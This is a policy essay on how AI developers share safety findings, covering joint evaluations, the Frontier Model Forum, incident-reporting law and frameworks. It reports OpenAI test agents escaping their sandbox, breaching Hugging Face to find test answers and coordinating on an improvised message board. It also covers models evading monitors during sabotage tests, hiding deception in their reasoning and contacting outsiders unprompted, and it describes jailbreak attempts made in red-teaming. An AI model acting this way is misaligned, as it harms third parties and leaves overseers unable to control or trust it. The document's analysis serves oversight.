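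Anthropic's tests had the opposite bias. It had built its test software for Claude, and the software required models to use tools by writing commands in the conversation text, which is not how OpenAI's models normally use them. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6 per cent of conversations, most often by writing that they would use a tool and then stopping. In a test of whether models could carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing, Claude succeeded much more often than OpenAI's models. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the test software, which discarded a model's private reasoning after each turn.

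Each company had designed its tests around how its own models tend to behave. OpenAI also found it useful to see its models tested for behavior it had not thought to check, such as reporting wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative.

The two companies do not appear to have published a second joint evaluation. Bowman and colleagues expected such exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and require experience with unfamiliar models. Anthropic also revoked OpenAI's access shortly after the tests in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*.

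### Open test software and system cards

Bowman and colleagues thought companies could reach more people by releasing their tests for anyone to use. OpenAI likewise concluded that standard test software would make future exercises easier, and thought government institutes could help provide it.

The British government's AI Security Institute had already released such software, called Inspect, in May 2024. A tester gives Inspect a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow and a rule for scoring the answers. It runs the test and records every message. In the example of the engineer's flawed test, a tester at another company could have spotted the ten-minute limit in the settings and rerun the test without it.

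In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which runs on Inspect and automates the kind of conversation the company had used to test OpenAI's models. The user only has to describe a situation in a few sentences. In December 2025 Google DeepMind, despite its limits on publishing papers, released the largest open set of interpretability tools so far, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

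Software like this includes more of a method than a paper does, because it contains the small settings that an author might leave out. However, users can't tell from the software alone which scores to distrust. Anthropic knew that its tool-use format put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, but someone who downloaded the same software without that warning might have concluded that the models were incompetent.

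Companies can also learn from one another's system cards. A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model, describing how it tested the model and what it found. The card for Claude 4 reported that the model sometimes contacted the authorities or the press when it believed it had found serious wrongdoing. Anthropic then tested OpenAI's models for the same behaviour and found that all of them occasionally did it too.

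Cards are useful to rivals only if they are prompt and detailed. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments after it delayed the safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the most capable systems were the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withheld their training code and dataset sizes.

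The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B− each. The other six companies it graded got a D+ or lower. But these grades depend partly on whether a company publishes its models' standing instructions and how it lobbies on regulation, so a good grade does not mean that rivals can learn much about how the company tests its models.

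### Public tests that go out of date

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks, with a scoring method, that anyone can use to compare models. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxic language. Four of them worked in industry at the time.

The developers knew that their benchmarks would lose value. Once a question is public, companies may collect it in their training data, and a model can then pass because it has seen the question before. One developer thought a question was valid only until he had shared it with anyone, and he gave each of his datasets an estimated expiry date. Models also eventually all score so well that a test no longer separates them. Tests become outdated as real dangers change, too. One developer mentioned the spread of bad advice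 about weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic, which an older test of harmful content would miss.

Yet only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. The others had not updated theirs since publication and had no plans to. Updating takes time and money, and the benchmark developers often did not know whether anyone used their work. One had posted his benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but never found out whether model developers had adopted it. He had meant to keep improving it, but without feedback he no longer had a reason to.

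The developers in industry said that their companies did not rely on published benchmarks. They tested with attacks by their own staff, records of user activity and user complaints, and they constantly adjusted these tests. The companies therefore had the information needed to keep the public tests current, but it did not reach the people who maintained them. Lean's Engine Reporter had given Cornish engineers that kind of feedback every month.

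Li and colleagues conducted only five interviews and found most of the participants through their own contacts. They also did not measure whether any benchmark had become less accurate. Companies might give more attention to a test of whether a model can help make a weapon than to one on toxic language. Still, the explanation is plausible, and the remedy would take little effort. Companies could tell a benchmark's creators that they use it, or why they stopped, without revealing their own tests. Li and colleagues suggest that a body such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology could collect this feedback, and that companies and universities could agree on when to retire a test.

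### What employees take with them

Researchers who change jobs can take unwritten knowledge with them. Jan Leike, who helped develop the 2017 training method, was at DeepMind when it came out, moved to OpenAI in 2021 and joined Anthropic in 2024. Dario Amodei, who also worked on it, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. *On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI employee as saying that breakthroughs tend to "diffuse around informally". This probably helps companies around San Francisco more than those further away, and the paper doubts that it would reach developers in China.

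Academics are also moving to AI companies. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger said many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on the best models. Joining lets them study models they could not otherwise study, but the company decides what they can publish.

In both California and Britain, employees who leave may use the general skill and experience they gained, but not their former employer's trade secrets. The engineer who found the flawed time limit could use her skill at spotting suspicious failures in a new job, but she could not take copies of the failed runs. It is less clear whether she could tell her new colleagues exactly which test was flawed, and she might stay silent rather than risk a lawsuit.

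California law makes almost all non-compete clauses void, so a safety researcher there could leave her job and join a rival the next day. British courts will enforce such a clause if it goes no further than is reasonable to protect a legitimate interest, such as confidential information. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind had used non-compete clauses of up to a year for some staff in Britain. After a year, much of what a safety researcher knows about particular models could be out of date. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models by the time they published their joint evaluation, less than two months after they finished testing.

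California companies can still sue over trade secrets. In 2017 the self-driving car company Waymo sued Uber, alleging that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 files before leaving to start a company that Uber then bought. Uber settled the next year for shares worth about $245 million. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to get xAI's trade secrets. OpenAI denied this. Neither case was about safety research, but such lawsuits give people who change jobs a reason to be careful about what they say, and safety findings can look a lot like other technical findings.

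### When a company's own model does the research

A company can hire researchers from a rival but can't hire the rival's model. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, published by AI Frontiers, points out that a company whose model can do research has a strong incentive to keep it internal, because selling it would help competitors catch up. When that article appeared, AI was generating over a quarter of Google's new code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research.

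Anthropic's half of the 2025 evaluation is an early example in safety. Claude conducted one set of conversations from prepared outlines. For a second set, Anthropic gave it only a short instruction to look for worrying behaviour in another model. Claude chose what to try, kept notes and stopped when it judged it was finished, typically after about 100 turns and half an hour. Anthropic repeated this 50 times for each model.

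Runs like these can leave a fuller record than human researchers usually do. A person who tries six approaches may write up only the one that worked. In one run, Claude tried to get lock-picking instructions by insisting that it did not want them. When that failed, it pretended to be designing a video game, which did not work well either. The record includes both attempts. If companies shared such records, rivals could learn from negative results that no one would otherwise have written up.

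People still had to interpret the records. Some of the highest scores for deception and self-preservation came from muddled conversations, because Claude often failed to set up the situation properly or lost track of what the other model had done. Bowman and colleagues knew this from reading the conversations, so they did not report those scores. A company that stopped having people read the conversations would no longer be able to tell which scores were wrong.

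A model's written reasoning may not fully explain what it did. OpenAI found that o3 was usually explicit when it planned to lie, whereas Claude Opus 4 often avoided mentioning deception when it was deceiving. Google DeepMind's interpretability tools are partly for finding such gaps between what a model writes and what happens inside it. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that checking models' alignment was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques.

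Rivals see even less. While cooperating with OpenAI, Anthropic could not run tests that required access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Anthropic's main set of conversations used an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4, trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. A rival with all of Anthropic's instructions, or a researcher who had left Anthropic, would need a similar model to repeat the work.

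## The Frontier Model Forum and the reporting of incidents

Papers, test software and people changing jobs spread only what someone happens to publish, release or remember. In July 2023 seven AI companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, promised the White House they would share safety information with one another and with governments. Six companies now exchange some of this information in confidence through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. California and the EU also require developers to report certain incidents to the authorities.

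### The White House commitments

In one of eight voluntary commitments to the White House, AI companies agreed to share information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for doing so. The White House did not arrange for anyone to check that they did. Other commitments included testing models before release, protecting them from theft and marking AI-generated images and sound. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024.

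Wang, Huang and colleagues audited all 16 companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (August 2025). They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. The average was 53 per cent.

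Four of the questions were about sharing information.

| What the auditors looked for | Companies with public evidence of it |
|---|---|
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 (56.3%) |
| Shares information with governments | 2 of 16 (12.5%) |
| Belongs to a forum or similar body for sharing | 16 of 16 (100%) |
| Belongs to one that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |

All 16 companies got the point for belonging to a forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies gave the government any non-public information through the consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing with governments, because they had signed agreements that let the institute test their models directly.

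Companies may have shared information despite the low scores, because they had not promised to publish evidence of what they shared, and a confidential warning to a rival leaves no public trace. Forum members averaged 74 per cent across all 30 questions, compared with 41 per cent for the other companies. But this gap is weak evidence that the Forum changed how its members behaved, because companies earned most of the points for sharing information on risks just by being members, and the members were also among the first to sign the commitments.

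### The Forum and its agreement

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in the same month as the first commitments, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is a nonprofit funded by its members and has a policy against lobbying. It still had the same six members in June 2026, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, a statement to Congress by the Forum's executive director (Meserole, 2026). The French developer Mistral, Elon Musk's xAI and all the Chinese developers were not members.

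At first the Forum mostly drew its members' attention to work that one of them was publishing anyway. For example, it notified researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Experts and lawyers from the member companies then spent about a year working out what else they could exchange. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement, a contract under which rivals exchange defined kinds of information in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories:

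- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a model or its safeguards, such as a new jailbreak.
- **Threats** are attempts to break into a model or tamper with it. A company might describe how a group of hackers tried to steal one.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.

The Forum describes the agreement as narrow and aimed at risks to national security and public safety. Harms such as biased hiring software and wrong medical advice would therefore normally fall outside it. Prices and product plans presumably would too.

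The agreement also limits how companies can use the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists permitted uses such as testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. A company that learned of a jailbreak could train its own model to resist it, but could not use the information simply to make a better product. This limit may be hard to enforce, because some safety methods, such as training on human feedback, also make a model more useful, and the brief does not explain how anyone would check compliance.

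In the example of the flawed ten-minute test, the engineer's company could tell the other members that the model completes dangerous tasks when given an hour, since that is a capability of concern. But her managers would have to decide to send the warning. The agreement is between companies, and nothing the Forum has published suggests that an employee could use it without her employer's approval.

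### What the members have exchanged

The Forum reported in February 2026 that members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. Its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* adds that the Forum had used the information-sharing agreement to write guidance on "dual-use" prompts, which could come from either a biology student or a would-be poisoner, and had also developed sets of test questions on such subjects. The Forum planned to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

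In its May brief, the Frontier Model Forum called the first year's results promising and said that the exchanges had led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it did not describe any of them. Neither document includes the text of the agreement or gives the number of items exchanged, so outsiders cannot tell whether all six companies contribute or most of them wait for the others. The nuclear industry's safety institute also keeps its reports confidential, but it publishes how many it receives and gives examples of faults that plants found as a result. The Forum could do the same without revealing any jailbreaks.

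It is plausible that members exchange jailbreaks, since keeping one secret brings little commercial advantage. Members have more reason to withhold a safety problem that would embarrass the company reporting it or reveal how it trains its models, and the Forum has not indicated whether they share such problems.

### Copying models through their outputs

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information to detect attempts to copy their models, according to Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026). In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on a strong "teacher" model's answers to a large number of questions. Companies often distill their own models, for instance to make a cheaper version, but the three companies objected to Chinese developers distilling theirs without permission. Each could presumably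 spot copying sooner if the others described the accounts and patterns of questions they had seen. Semafor does not mention whether the companies shared this information through the Forum.

Meserole argued that stopping such copying protects the public, because a student model can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. Hackers working for a foreign government could then use the student model, and anyone else could too if its developer released it openly. He told Congress that efforts to secure American infrastructure would fail unless they also dealt with copying.

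The danger is real, but the companies would have a strong reason to cooperate even without it. If a Chinese developer copied Claude's abilities and added equally good safeguards, most of the danger that Meserole describes would disappear, but Anthropic could lose just as many customers to the cheaper copy. Meserole also speaks for a body funded by the companies that lose this business. Chinese state media, which had their own interest in the matter, called the report evidence of American "anxiety" about China's progress. The exchange probably serves both the public and the companies.

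### Project Glasswing

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it gave access to Project Glasswing, a group of more than 40 companies including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and JPMorganChase. Unlike the Forum, whose members mainly exchange information about AI models, Glasswing gives its members a model to use. They may use it only to find and fix flaws in important software, and they share what they learn with one another.

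Madhavi Singh, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, objected that companies outside the group can neither use the model nor hear what members learn from it. Google, for example, can use it to secure its own web browser while makers of competing browsers wait. The security firm CrowdStrike is a member, but many smaller security firms are not. OpenAI and Meta were not members either, and Singh could not establish how Anthropic had chosen the members. She thought the arrangement might break competition law and wanted the government to review it.

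Some of the benefit of Glasswing reaches outsiders. When Apple or Microsoft repairs an operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer. The members' experience of searching for flaws with a model like Mythos does not spread in that way, so a small security firm would get the repaired software but still have to work out the method for itself. Anthropic had a good reason to restrict the model, since criminals could have used it too, but that reason applies much less to general lessons about organising a search and checking the results. Members could publish those lessons after repairing the flaws.

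### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Forum's May 2026 brief separates three activities that people often confuse.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happens | All the time | After an event that meets a set definition, by a deadline | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
| Who takes part | Developers, researchers, governments | The developer and a public authority | The developer's own teams, people affected and outside experts |
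| Purpose | To learn and prevent harm | To let the authority oversee safety | To stop the damage and repair it |

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a duty to report should cover only clearly defined and fairly serious events. Officials may miss an important report among hundreds of trivial ones if the definition is too broad, and each company will interpret it differently if it is vague. The Forum thinks near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, should mostly be reported through voluntary channels. It also warns that companies will share less if telling a rival about a problem automatically requires them to report it to a regulator.

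This warning is reasonable, but the Frontier Model Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they gain from narrow definitions. Keeping the two channels apart could also let companies discuss a hazard among themselves while the authorities know nothing about it, as Dow and its competitors did with dioxin in 1965. The Forum told a government workshop in May 2026 that it has no part in compulsory incident reporting.

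The Forum's members could agree, without any new law, to make private reporting of near misses compulsory, as American nuclear utilities did.

### Legal duties in California and the EU

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must do so within 15 days of discovering an incident, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger, according to Brookings. The report must give the incident's date and nature (law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Large developers must also send the office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, normally every three months (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*).

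Other developers learn very little from these reports. The office or the attorney general may pass a report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, but the public cannot obtain it under California's public records law. According to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, the office writes one report a year that combines the incidents and removes the companies' names. An engineer at another company trying to prevent the same failure would probably need more detail, and sooner.

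The threshold for reporting is also high. The law requires a report only if an incident kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. An analysis for the California Assembly defines a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, also counts dangerously deceptive behaviour by a model outside an evaluation as a reportable incident.

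The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to keep track of serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice sets deadlines for companies that have signed it. A company must make a first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, or within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. These reports also go to the authorities and not to other developers.

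### The OpenAI escape of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, and had turned off many of the usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. Many copies of the models worked as agents, acting on their own on separate tasks, and OpenAI thought it had isolated them from the internet. They got out through flaws in a service that fetched software for them, then broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing models and data, to look for the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board that other agents had improvised, and about 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

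OpenAI's technical report and other public accounts show who learned what, and when.

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed what | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI reported a flaw its agents had exploited in the software-fetching service | JFrog, which makes the software |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an unknown AI agent had broken in, and that it had told law enforcement | The public |
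| 20 July | OpenAI said its agents were probably involved | Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted its involvement and gave preliminary findings | The public |
| 28 July | OpenAI added that its agents had also used accounts on four other services | The public, while notifying the services' owners directly |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its full technical report | The public |

Hugging Face was the first to announce the break-in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruders had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but the company did not know whose agents they were. OpenAI admitted five days later that its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

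OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. It had not yet discovered its agents' part in the attack. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate suspicious activity on its network. The next day they found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' involvement within about a day of discovering it.

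Reuters had reported that OpenAI realised what had happened only after Hugging Face went public. OpenAI replied that the account contained inaccuracies but did not specify them, according to Reuters' *OpenAI finds evidence other AI agents escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI's later technical report supports Reuters at least on when OpenAI realised what had happened.

The more serious delay came earlier. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet during training, and a team at OpenAI had noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents using the software-fetching service as a message board. OpenAI acknowledges that the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the service broke down in early July, OpenAI repaired it and told JFrog about the flaw. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents found another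 way out the next day.

JFrog therefore learned about a fault in its software, but other AI developers did not learn that agents had found it and were using it to help one another. The Forum's agreement could probably have covered such a warning, because it lists "model autonomy" as an example of a capability of concern. OpenAI's statement of 21 July and its August summary do not mention the Forum, so it is unclear whether members heard anything before the public did. OpenAI's leaders had not yet recognised the danger themselves, so they could hardly have warned rivals about it.

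It might have helped if Forum members had promised to tell one another whenever a model reached the internet without permission, even if nothing else happened. The team that noticed this in May would then not have needed to judge how important it was. The flight data that airlines pool have the same advantage, since they do not depend on a pilot's decision to report something.

### What other developers could learn

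Executives at AI companies soon demanded more detail. OpenAI promised on 24 July to publish a technical report "for everyone", according to Fortune (2026). Within days, Hugging Face published its own 23-page report with OpenAI's help. Fortune described continuing pressure on OpenAI to share what it had learned. The full report came five weeks after OpenAI's first statement.

It was useful when it came. A developer that had never had such an incident could take at least four practical lessons from OpenAI's account:

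- Include a way to stop. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents that could not succeed honestly kept looking for other ways to succeed.
- Keep some safeguards on during tests. In a later experiment, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses.
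- Monitor tests as well as products. OpenAI already had a system that read models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not applied it to these tests.
- Decide in advance who can stop a test. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI calculated that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate needs some caution because OpenAI had improved its monitoring methods after the incident, using what it had learned about the agents' behaviour. The improved methods will naturally look better on that incident than on the next one.

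Outsiders learned less about how OpenAI's managers had made their decisions. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour and published their findings on the same day as OpenAI. But OpenAI limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, as Mission Local reported, although the first signs had appeared in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. OpenAI disclosed some of its mistakes, such as the advice on 27 June, but another company trying to avoid the same mistakes would want to know why sensible people had given that advice.

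Public disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, which private sharing had not done. OpenAI also found that other agents had escaped their test environments earlier in the year. Shortly after the July announcement, KQED pointed out that silence from the other developers did not mean they had nothing to report, and Meta did later disclose incidents.

### Why OpenAI did not have to report it

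At a hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Nobody had died or been injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the attack had happened during an evaluation. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI did communicate with law enforcement and other authorities. The state's attorney general later announced an investigation.

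The threshold is therefore poorly suited to the incidents other developers could learn most from. When an AI system breaks into another company and harms nobody, everyone has a chance to fix the problem before it does serious harm. If developers have to report only after a death, they and the state lose that chance. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

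OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted the law to require monitoring during training and testing for serious incidents, such as a model breaking through another company's security and exposing its confidential information. That would address the gap in monitoring, but people outside the company would not learn what happened through monitoring alone. In November, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, concluded that California still needed to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, so they may have the same problem.

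The European Commission held talks with OpenAI and Anthropic after the break-ins, according to Techlusive's *OpenAI uncovers more AI agent escapes while probing Hugging Face security breach* (2026). It is less clear whether OpenAI had a duty to report in Europe. The Code of Practice's category for serious cybersecurity breaches seems to fit the attack well. But the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the AI Act is mostly about models that companies put on the market.

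### The Australian review

In a separate incident, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government ordered a rapid review by several agencies and released the review's 18 recommendations on 10 November 2026. According to *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Piper Alderman, the government called the incident unacceptable and the disclosure inadequate.

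The review recommended that Australia consider making developers report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving AI agents by a fixed deadline. A model can act against its developer's intentions without injuring anyone, so a duty to report misaligned behaviour could cover many events that California's threshold leaves out. The government accepted all the recommendations and on the same day announced plans for a law that would require frontier developers to report incidents rapidly, with a new regulator to enforce it. It has not yet published a draft, so it is unclear which incidents would count or how quickly companies would have to report them.

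The review also recommended exploring legal protection for companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities. A parliamentary committee had made a similar proposal in October. Under its "limited use" approach, the law would restrict how the authorities could use a company's voluntary report against it. For example, if an AI agent entered a government server and left without copying anything, a developer without this protection might have to choose between reporting the event and risking a penalty, and saying nothing in the hope that nobody noticed. Protection would make reporting less risky, though the authorities could presumably still act on evidence they found elsewhere. The government had accepted the recommendation to explore this protection, but did not mention it when announcing the new law.

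The Australian proposal would protect companies, whereas the similar bargain in American aviation protects individuals. An OpenAI employee who noticed a near miss would still depend on her managers to report it, and they might prefer not to. If Australia's regulator kept its reports to itself, as California's office mostly does, instead of publishing them without names, as NASA does, the engineers best able to prevent the next near miss would not learn about earlier ones.

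## Common safety standards and the plan for an industry authority

Developers could adopt or ignore the lessons in OpenAI's account of its July 2026 escape. A common standard would require them all to adopt the same lessons and let outsiders check whether they had. Most frontier developers already publish safety frameworks, but each writes them in its own terms. As of early December 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up an authority to write shared standards but had not yet done so.

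### From one company's policy to a legal duty

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. All three require stronger safeguards once a model shows certain dangerous abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies promised governments that they would each publish a safety framework. Twelve had done so by the time the nonprofit SaferAI assessed them in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Six others that had made the promise, including Mistral and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, had not.

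The EU's Code of Practice requires every company that signed its safety chapter in July 2025 to have a safety framework. California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish one since January 2026. A document that one company first wrote voluntarily became a legal duty in a little over two years. Boiler rules took about twenty years to go from an insurer's specifications to state law in Massachusetts. Boiler makers could look up how much pressure a given drum could bear, but the laws on AI frameworks mostly let each company decide how much risk is acceptable.

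### Biological weapons in three frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The table compares the first level at which each company's 2025 framework required stronger safeguards.

| | Anthropic (May 2025) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the level | CBRN-3 | High capability | CBRN uplift 1 |
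| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Biological and chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear |
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices" with basic relevant training | People with low to moderate resources |
| How much help counts | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what tools available in 2021 could give | Enough to add severe expected harm in the company's reference scenarios |

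These definitions can lead to different answers about the same model. Suppose a new model helps a biology graduate far more than any tool from 2021 could, but no more than chatbots that are already widely available. OpenAI compares models with 2021 tools, so the new model could reach its threshold. Google DeepMind judges its levels relative to "widely available" models, according to SaferAI, so it might conclude that the new model added little. Anthropic's framework also let the company lower its required safeguards if a rival had already released an equally dangerous model without them.

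In practice, each of the three companies took extra precautions with a model in 2025 because it might have reached the company's biological threshold, as METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) points out. The models were Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Because the companies acted before they were sure, they did not have to settle exactly where each threshold lay.

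The differences still make it harder for the companies to share what they know. If OpenAI warned Google that a model had reached "High", Google's staff could not tell from that word whether the model would also reach CBRN uplift 1. They would need the test, the scores and OpenAI's interpretation of them. An engineer who moved between the two companies would have to learn new terms for much the same danger.

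A company can also change its definitions. Google DeepMind's earlier framework had a threshold for models that sped up AI research substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The September 2025 version refers only to "historical rates", which outsiders would find harder to check. It also dropped the names of the councils that review safety decisions. SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes. In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development unilaterally, but it explained its reasons publicly and at length.

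The reasons for a change are safety knowledge too. A new employee who reads only the latest version cannot tell whether colleagues changed the old threshold because they learned it was wrong or because they found it inconvenient. A public log of changes and the reasons for them would preserve this knowledge with very little effort.

### How the frameworks scored

SaferAI's researchers judged each framework against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who decides and who checks). A framework scored 0 per cent on any criterion it did not mention, and 75 per cent or more where it made a firm, detailed commitment. Phrases such as "we may consider" lowered the score. Overall scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of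 18.

One of the 65 criteria was whether the company had committed to sharing information with industry peers and governments.

| Company | Overall score | Sharing with peers and governments |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 90% |
| Meta | 21% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 75% |
| xAI | 16% | 25% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 50% |
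| Magic | 11% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% | 25% |

A company's overall score barely reflects its score for sharing. Sharing makes up a third of the transparency score, transparency makes up 5 per cent of the governance score, and governance makes up a quarter of the total, so sharing counts for about 0.4 per cent of the overall score. OpenAI could therefore come second overall with 10 per cent for sharing.

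Anthropic scored 90 per cent because it specified what it would share and with whom. It promised to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protection than the company's ordinary standard, and to share worrying findings about CBRN weapons with bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI's framework mentioned working with government and industry but did not specify what the company would tell them.

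The researchers scored only what companies had promised in their frameworks, and some companies may do more than they promise, others less. OpenAI has shared more than its score reflects, since it belongs to the Forum and has published tests of Anthropic's models. xAI, by contrast, released Grok 4 without the report on its tests that its framework had led people to expect. A written promise probably matters most when a company would rather withhold information. SaferAI also disclosed a conflict of interest, since it had helped write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third.

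Rival companies could learn a lot from one another's documents. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. Some of the best provisions came from companies that do not build the most capable models. Nvidia promised regular safety drills and G42 promised yearly outside audits. Companies outside the leading five had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. They may have been more willing to make bold promises because they were less likely to have to act on them.

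The gap between typical and best practice was widest in governance, at 55 percentage points, and narrowest in analysing risks, at 22. SaferAI says this is because AI companies have not copied the good governance that already exists in banks and nuclear plants, whereas nobody yet has good methods for measuring some AI risks. If so, a standards body could improve governance fairly quickly but would need new research before writing good rules on measurement.

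All twelve companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, so none could copy a good promise on this from a rival.

### The EU Code and METR's template

The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is the nearest thing to a common framework. It applies to signatories that develop the most powerful general-purpose models. They must always consider four risks: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale manipulation of people. For each risk, a company analyses how likely and serious the harm is, decides whether that is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it isn't. It must also make particular people responsible for each risk, and send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market.

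The Code records procedures, such as which questions to ask and in what order. It contains no thresholds of its own, so a company could follow every step and still set its limits too high. It also doesn't pass on much of what companies learn by following it. The AI Office gets the full reports, but a company has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. A tester at a rival company would learn more from a detailed system card.

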